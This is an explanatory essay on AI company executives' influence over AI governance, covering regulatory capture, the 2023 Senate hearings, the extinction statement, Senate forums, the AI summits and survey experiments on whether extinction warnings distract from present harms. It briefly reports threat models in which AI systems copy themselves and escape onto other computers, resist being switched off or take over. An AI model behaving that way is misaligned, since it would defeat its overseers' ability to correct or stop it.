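# How AI company leaders influence AI governance, and what role industry should have in it

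## The claims and the terms they depend on

AI governance covers the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that determine how companies may build and sell artificial intelligence. The chief executives of the frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, play a large part in the debate about it. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified about AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called that year for an international body like the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. Since then, the companies have tried to influence the European Union's AI Act, state safety laws in California and New York, and federal legislation in the United States. Several of the executives also warn that AI could kill or disempower humanity.

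Arguments about the role of AI company leaders in governance tend to conflate three claims. Critics make the influence claim, that executives have disproportionate influence on the governance agenda (the problems and remedies that lawmakers and officials take seriously at a given time). They also make the distraction claim, that executives' emphasis on existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Defenders answer with the expertise claim, that technical knowledge makes executives legitimate and necessary stakeholders, meaning parties with an interest in the decision who may claim to be heard.

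### Why the claims come apart

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, argues that a few corporations dominate generative AI and that their power shapes how policymakers understand AI safety. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday is a distraction that lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that such talk is what gives executives their influence. They point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but by playing risks down, and they argue that existing power and money are enough to explain the prominence of AI executives. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral source, but the tobacco comparison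 holds regardless.

It also suggests how the influence claim could be true by itself. Suppose executives never mention extinction, persuade lawmakers that any regulation would hand the lead to China, and offer no information that officials could not get from a university. They would have great influence without distracting anyone with existential risk or contributing special expertise.

The distraction claim can also be true on its own. Executives' warnings might lead newspapers, charities and research funders to neglect discrimination and fraud, while lawmakers ignore the executives and learn the technical facts from independent evaluators, outside organisations that test the companies' models. The expertise claim could likewise be the only true one. A company might hold test results that officials need to draft any sensible rule, but present them at a hearing where it has one of a dozen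 seats, and lawmakers might then act on both child safety and biological weapons.

"Legitimate and necessary" also combines a factual claim, that officials need a company's knowledge, with a claim about who should decide, that this need entitles the company's chief executive to a say in the rule. Officials can need the company's data without owing anyone a say.

### Existential risk and present harms

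Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction, because most of the public debate is about that. They describe two routes to it. People could cause mass death with AI by accident or malice, for example with an engineered pathogen, or AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist correction. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, lost work and harm to children.

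Some possible harms are neither present harms nor existential catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a few thousand people. Safety laws may target this range by setting a catastrophic-harm threshold, the number of casualties or amount of damage above which the law applies. Swoboda and colleagues show that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. But an executive who backs a law on catastrophic harm is not necessarily asking for one on extinction.

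Remedies do not divide as neatly as risks do. A duty to publish test results could help against both kinds of risk, but removing bias from training data ranks high for someone worried about discrimination and may look useless to someone worried about loss of control. Concern about one kind of risk can distract from the other only where their remedies compete for money, staff or legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, calls the distraction claim contested and distinguishes what individuals worry about from what institutions fund, study and regulate. The distinction matters because a voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at once, while a committee with time for only one bill has to choose which to address.

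### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people discuss, rather than over the decisions they make once discussion has begun. The idea owes much to a dispute over who held power in American cities. Sociologists kept finding that a small elite ran local politics, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. Robert Dahl, one of the political scientists, studied New Haven, Connecticut, and proposed a rough test of influence that counts how often a person successfully initiates an important policy over opposition, initiates one that nobody opposes, or vetoes someone else's.

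Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that such a count covers only half of power. A group also exercises power when it sustains values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up for decision. They took an example from Dahl's own material. A citizens' commission in New Haven never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it was virtually powerless. But he also noted that the mayor was skilled at guessing what the commission would support. Bachrach and Baratz observed that the same record would also fit a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. Similarly, a senator who drops a licensing clause before the first draft because she expects AI companies to fight it leaves no vote or amendment to count.

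Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of nondecisions lumps together covert control by somebody and the general bias of a political system, and that it does little to help empirical work. Recent research on AI runs into the same difficulty. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed testimony at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She argues that senators adopted industry witnesses' view that AI is inevitable, and that this view closed off proposals to slow it down. Senator Richard Blumenthal did dismiss a pause in AI development, saying he did not think it would happen. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter asking for one.

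It is harder to say whether industry gave him that idea. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, that the AI genie is already out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and the Nvidia witness at the third. Senators and executives may simply have shared an opinion. A convincing case that executives set the agenda needs evidence that someone made a proposal, that it was dropped, and that the executives did something to get it dropped.

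### Regulatory capture, strict and weak

Regulatory capture concerns outcomes. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which no company has. They may seek subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices.

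Established firms often prefer barriers against competitors to cash subsidies. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry if existing refiners had not had to share it with every newcomer. Stigler also noted that the federal board in charge of airlines had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses too little to have much reason to study the matter, while the firms have a great deal at stake.

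Applied to AI, the theory predicts that leading companies will ask for licences, tests and reporting duties that they can afford and start-ups cannot. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, so courts should mostly govern AI with existing general law. That conclusion follows if this kind of influence is the main danger.

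Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese re-examine his study of truck weight limits. Stigler found that states with longer rail hauls, where railroads faced less competition from trucks, allowed heavier trucks, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. But those states may also have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people. Stigler also assumed that whatever benefits an industry harms the public, but a mandatory safety test could protect established companies by burdening start-ups and still prevent deaths.

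*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, later described the opposite case, "corrosive capture", in which firms press for weaker rules or for none. It judges this probably far more common today than the pursuit of entry barriers. Because the two forms produce opposite requests, a company's support for regulation, or its opposition, is weak evidence of capture. Some requests also combine the two forms. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer says that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, which spares the company new expense and binds its competitors. Companies also accuse one another of capture when it suits them, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of those accusations.

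### Why influence is not yet capture

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The mechanisms need not be corrupt. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policy at scale, lists superior expertise, agenda-setting and the movement of staff between government and industry. Influence by any of these routes is capture only if the resulting policy goes against the public interest, so a company that persuades a legislature to adopt a rule that benefits the public has not engaged in capture. A bad law written with no company involved is a policy failure, but it isn't capture either.

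Benefit to the industry does not prove capture either. In 1927 American regulators refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and historians commonly blamed the established stations, which gained from the refusal. Moss and Carpenter report that there is essentially no evidence that the stations were responsible. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision.

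*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest is, in terms that others could show to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry acted with intent and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. If an executive sincerely believes that extinction is the main danger, and their advice produces a lopsided law, that could be capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use. It would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the executive did not knowingly push policy away from the public interest. The looser definition suits the AI debate better because outsiders cannot check an executive's sincerity, though it also makes capture easier to allege.

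Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when it reduces a rule's net benefits below the level at which the rule is worth having, and weak otherwise. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cutoff of zero, capture could destroy nearly 6 units of value and the public would still be better off with the rule. The likelihood of some capture is therefore not enough to support Dickinson's case for few new laws. Where the capture is corrosive, repealing the rule would give the industry the rest of what it wanted.

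### Disproportionate to what?

The claim that company leaders influence AI governance depends on how influence is measured, and different measures can give different answers. The easiest to apply is the share of invitations that go to industry. Leach counts industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants in the Senate hearings, but elsewhere counts 21 people who testified, so the share is either 63 or 48 per cent. It also depends on her categories, since she lists Bengio under both academia and the technology industry. An invitation shows that industry had access but not that anyone listened, and there is no rule for what the right share would be.

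Another measure, suggested by Dahl's test, is the share of an executive's proposals that lawmakers adopt. This comes closer to measuring influence, but it counts proposals that lawmakers would have adopted anyway and misses policies that the executive kept them from considering. It also requires knowing what the executive really asked for, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

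The gap between the outcome and what the public wants is the measure most directly relevant to capture, but also the hardest to make. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to define the public interest by the repeated choices of majorities or by a calculation of welfare, and experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A gap may also have causes other than industry influence, such as the many points at which the American system lets a minority block a bill. If companies helped shape the opinions that pollsters measure, the absence of a gap is weak evidence against capture.

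### Four questions for each case

No single measure is enough, so it makes sense to ask the same questions about every law, summit or campaign in which executives took part.

1. What did executives ask for?
2. What did lawmakers or officials adopt?
3. What did they leave out?
4. What did the executives know that others did not?

Comparing the answers to the first two questions gives Dahl's measure of influence, provided that the requests include private ones and that someone checks who else wanted the same thing. What lawmakers left out can be evidence of agenda-setting or of distraction, which are different findings. If a bill omits liability for companies, executives may have kept the issue off the agenda. If it omits discrimination or harm to children, that gives some support to the distraction claim, but only if a proposal on the subject was under consideration and was displaced by one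 about existential risk.

The question about knowledge tests the expertise claim, and general technical skill does not answer it. A regulated company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. According to Moss and Carpenter, the political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that regulators of complex industries may lean toward business even while pursuing the public interest, because they need specialised information that business holds. An executive's knowledge counts in favour of a role in making policy if it changed what lawmakers wrote and they could not have got it from an academic or an independent evaluator, or by legally requiring disclosure.

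## The warnings of 2023 and who was invited to discuss them

The first of the 2023 warnings was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By December nearly 34,000 people had signed it, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record of Senate meetings on AI. Bengio and Russell signed, and so did Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The leading companies did not want the pause, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

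The organisers cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected at the end of March. They argued that concern should centre on the practices of companies claiming to build "powerful digital minds" rather than on these imaginary minds. They pointed to exploited workers, large-scale data theft, synthetic media that spread prejudice and falsehood, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted regulation requiring companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

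Their reply contains much of what critics later said about executives, though it was aimed at a letter that a non-profit had organised and that the heads of the three best-known laboratories had not signed. They complained that talk of machine minds hides the people and corporations responsible for the harm, which could be true no matter who is talking.

### A licence for powerful models

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies. Altman and Montgomery had already met senators in private. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thanking them both for "helping to guide what we're going to do".

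Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

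Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the scheme would cover. Altman replied that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models that existed then. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

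Stigler's theory predicts this kind of request, and the exemption for small companies does not fully remove the suspicion, because a start-up would need the government's permission once its models were good enough to threaten OpenAI's. But others wanted licensing for their own reasons. Marcus, who told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan boiled down to "trust us", proposed a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review modelled on the approval of new drugs. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. The objection came from someone in industry, Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI and told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported one.

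Extinction took up little of the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

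The senators mostly asked about harms that were already happening or close at hand. Amy Klobuchar had got ChatGPT to invent the address of a polling place. Marsha Blackburn asked how musicians would be paid if a model could write songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Others raised liability, privacy, local newspapers and languages other than English. Altman agreed that many of these problems were serious, but his detailed proposals were about future models. He told Durbin that he did not yet know "exactly what the right answer here is" on liability, and he told Blackburn that OpenAI was still asking artists what they wanted. This gives the distraction claim a little support, since the most influential witness had worked out remedies only for future risks, but he did not keep the senators from asking about more immediate ones.

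Altman's testimony is mixed evidence for the expertise claim. He could describe how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, which few outsiders could have done. It would have been more useful to know what data OpenAI had used to train the model. Marcus raised this with the subcommittee, saying "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not," and Altman did not go on to disclose it. When Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send him names.

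### One sentence about extinction

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories wanted the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", along with other large-scale dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. Of the first 50 signatories the Center lists, 22 held posts at universities or public research institutes and 21 worked for companies. The other seven include a member of Congress and a former United Nations official. The Center classes Hassabis and Amodei as AI scientists and Altman among "other notable figures".

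The organisers said in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement they posted the same day, that they hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming absurd. They also noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, but none from Meta.

The sentence commits its signatories to no remedy. In March the three chief executives had declined to ask for a pause, which would have burdened their companies, and in May they acknowledged the danger without accepting any limit on their work. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what an executive wanted from lawmakers. This doesn't show that the executives were insincere, because a person can believe in a danger and still think a six-month pause is a bad response to it.

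Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, did not accept that one risk had to compete with the other. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he wrote that governments should confront the threat to human existence while they grapple with misinformation and malicious use. *Nature*'s editors took the opposite view in their editorial of 27 June. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also argued that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion while other communities are left out, a claim that was tested by the meetings of the following months.

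### Promises in place of a licence

On 21 July the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to carry out new security testing, guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, also lists sharing information about risks. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September.

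Two of Altman's three proposals survived here in a softer form. The companies would test their models and let outsiders probe them, but nobody would issue licences or be able to revoke them. Much of the rest described what the companies said they already did. Altman had told the Senate in May that OpenAI brought in external experts and tested for dangerous capabilities before a release. This resembles the request that a congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, for rules that codify a large company's existing practice.

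The companies do not deserve all the blame for the gap. A president cannot create a licensing agency without Congress, so promises may have been close to the most the White House could get that summer. The list also covered present harms. Watermarks, for example, address deepfakes and fraud but not loss of control.

President Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order that required developers of models above a computing threshold to notify the government and share their safety test results. Altman had said this kind of threshold would be the easiest to set. The order was the closest the United States came to his proposal, but it only required companies to report.

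### The Senate's closed forums

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, on 13 September, but were not allowed to ask questions. In the Senate Democrats' *Transcript*, Schumer later described the guests as "a diverse group of participants". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed-door sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent".

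Miller estimated that about 60 per cent of the first forum's guests came from high-profile technology companies. Schumer and his three co-hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published official attendance lists. Their list for the first forum has 31 names, while Miller counted 22, probably because the list includes people who accompanied a chief executive. Four of the nine lists are sorted by employer below, with Bill Gates counted under Microsoft, his former company.

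| Forum | Companies and investors | Trade associations | Unions | Advocacy groups and think tanks | Universities | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forum | 16 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Workforce | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AI risks | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| National security | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The later forums were more mixed than the first. After six of them, Miller counted 108 guests, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta fill 11 of the 174 places on the official lists for all nine forums.

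The frontier companies had a small minority of the seats, but six of their 11 were at the first forum, which two-thirds of the Senate attended. Only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of the forum on AI risks, where Bengio and Russell spoke. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, said she was unhappy that the least balanced session had also been the most visible.

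The executives and senators talked mainly about issues other than extinction. According to FedScoop, Schumer told reporters after the first forum that they had discussed health care, elections, displaced workers, immigration, transparency and who the regulators should be. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, left the second forum frustrated. He told FedScoop that he had met "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks" and that another guest had said outright that they should not talk about such things. That forum's guests included the investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr.

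Schumer devoted one of his nine forums to what he called doomsday scenarios. He opened it by asking each of the 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on a catastrophe from AGI. Several answered zero. Russell told Miller that these answers "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in the matter, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited people with a stake in denying the risk. His account warrants some caution because he was a party to the argument. If he is right, most of the industry's guests were playing down the risk of extinction, as tobacco and energy executives did with their own industries' risks. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were unusual among business leaders in emphasizing it.

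The guests also discussed the suspicion that alarm about AI is a bid for regulatory capture. Several of them told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea. Seven of the 17 people present came from companies and investment firms, so the group was not the best judge of that question, but the critics of industry who were there had every chance to argue the point.

### Bletchley

On 24 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. This sequence fits the influence claim better than anything at the Senate hearing does, but it doesn't prove it, because press coverage of other warnings may also have influenced ministers. Hinton, for example, had left Google at the start of May to speak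 freely about the dangers.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave the summit's subject as "frontier AI" and said the hosts would bring together a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), the organisers planned to split the places roughly between ministers, chief executives of top AI companies, academics and civil society.

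That rule for invitations favoured some groups, even if no one intended it. The people who had already thought about frontier AI were mostly those who built it and those who worried about its largest risks. A union that had spent years on automated hiring and firing had experience in a different area. Bachrach and Baratz would have seen the rule as a procedure that keeps certain issues from coming up, though Debnam would have asked who had arranged it.

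More than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to its own *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signatories, quoted by UNI Global Union, called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. They preferred to discuss problems such as workers fired by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They also called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*.

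The critics' complaint about the summit's subject was accurate, since the government had confined it to frontier AI, but their complaint about the guests was only partly accurate. The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, but also the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present harms. The critics had a stronger case about workers and affected communities than about campaigners and researchers.

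Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, but with less emphasis.

Chief executives' warnings did not force governments to neglect present harms. The British government made extinction and other extreme risks the theme of its Bletchley summit, while the Senate hosts gave them one of their nine sessions. On the summit's first day, Schumer held forums on the workforce and on high-impact uses of AI such as lending, housing and policing. Five union officials attended the first, and Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, attended the second.

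### Scientists had warned first

Extinction warnings about AI are much older than the AI companies, though critics often treat them as something executives invented, or at least as a form of advertising. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He added that such a machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

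The modern argument is similar, and academics did much to develop it. Russell, the co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has argued for years that a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal would resist attempts to switch it off. Hinton and Bengio, whose research underlies today's models, are the first two signatories of the extinction statement. Bengio and Russell had also signed the letter calling for a pause, which the companies refused. Even Altman's remark about the greatest threat to humanity dates from early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

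Hinton and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, repeated the warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Forbes Australia* reported that Christiano told the audience he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

This history weakens the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, but most of the claim about company leaders' influence still holds. Turing's lecture did not lead any government to hold a summit. Scientists supplied the argument, including some who were close to the industry. Hinton had spent a decade at Google, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI. The executives brought access to ministers and the authority of people warning about their own product. It's hard to say how much attention the scientists would have got without them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors objected to the argument's effects,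 and its age does not answer that objection. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether the argument draws attention away from present harms.

### What lasted

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, included the licensing proposal in a framework for AI legislation. An independent oversight body would license the developers of powerful models. The framework did not become law. By Dahl's measure, Altman therefore had no influence, although he had helped to put a proposal before the Senate that few senators had discussed a year earlier.

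Altman's own position was shifting by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. President Trump had by then rescinded Biden's executive order. *Nature*'s editors had feared that talk of doomsday would feed a race between countries and weaken the case for regulation. Competition had indeed become a main argument for lighter regulation, but Altman was now making that argument by talking about innovation and American leadership.

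Schumer's forums led to a report, which the four senators in the Working Group published in May 2024. Its most definite request was that federal spending on non-defence AI reach at least $32 billion a year, a level proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired that commission and attended two of the forums. The guests at the second forum, including the head of a civil rights organisation, had unanimously backed the commission's figures. Industry stood to gain from the spending, as did the university researchers at the forum.

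The report was much vaguer about risk. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to "consider a resilient risk regime" based on what AI systems can do, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. It asked them to define AGI better and to estimate how likely it was. It did not recommend licensing or a new regulator. The group was firmer on some present harms. It supported a strong federal privacy law and asked for legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but on discrimination it asked committees only to explore how AI might affect parts of the population differently. Concern about extinction had not displaced present harms from the report, but both received much less emphasis than research funding.

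ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, found "little follow up" to the senators' work and said Congress had still not imposed rules on AI. The best-known exception, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, addresses a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. By September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were again asking for more federal oversight, but President Trump led the opposition to their calls and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

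The summits moved away from Bletchley's theme of safety faster than the executives did. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity as themes, and sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. France dropped "safety" from the title and held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. It covered AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

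Amodei complained after the Paris summit that it had been a "missed opportunity" to address the technology's growing risks. Civil society groups had used the same words about Bletchley, for the opposite reason. Amodei's complaint is evidence that the executives who warn about catastrophe did not control the international agenda. But the industry as a whole did well commercially in Paris, where President Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

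India called its February 2026 meeting in Delhi the "AI Impact Summit" and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, science, economic growth and wider access to computing power.

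## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction may be making any of three claims. The warnings might make the public worry less about present harms such as discrimination and fraud, take up lawmakers' time and change what laws cover, or draw money and researchers toward distant risks. Researchers have tested the effect on public concern in experiments. The evidence on lawmaking consists of counts of bills and documents, which cannot show whether the warnings caused any change. There is very little evidence on funding.

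Every version of the distraction argument requires that extinction warnings caused the neglect of present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, who examine the argument premise by premise, doubt that critics have established this. Talk of extinction and investment in AI grew together, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply, because it attracted investment and so gave people more to worry about. They accept that warnings could distract to some extent if they were very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. The extinction statement of May 2023 is abstract, but it does not play down current harms.

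### What people worry about after reading the warnings

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

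Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

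Respondents then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The February experiment asked only about AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

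| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

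A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upward because testing dozens of hypotheses will produce some striking results by chance. Only the February rise in perceived capability has an adjusted P value clearly below 0.05, and it is the opposite of the effect critics feared.

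The fall of 0.42 points in Hoes and Gilardi's May experiment is the result most favourable to the distraction claim, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their June experiment was larger, had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random, and found a small rise. The reported figures for June imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. A difference between countries could still explain the gap, since half of the May respondents were British and all the June respondents were American.

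The June respondents, including those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes's conclusion in the University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, was more careful than the paper's title. She said only that debate about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

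### What five headlines cannot show

Ratings can show whether warnings make people think present harms are less serious, but not whether people spend less time on those harms. Hoes and Gilardi also asked respondents to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition. Both tasks come closer to a choice, but they relied on the ratings to judge whether warnings distract people from present harms.

The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. By February 2024, everyone in the control group had lived through almost a year of news about extinction. If that news had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not show the drop. Concern about present harms was high in the control group too, so a very large earlier drop seems unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

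The respondents were members of the public who take surveys on a website called Prolific, not legislators, and nobody lobbied them or asked them to choose between two bills. An executive who meets a minister several times a year might well change that minister's priorities, and a survey of the public would not show this.

### Which warnings make people act

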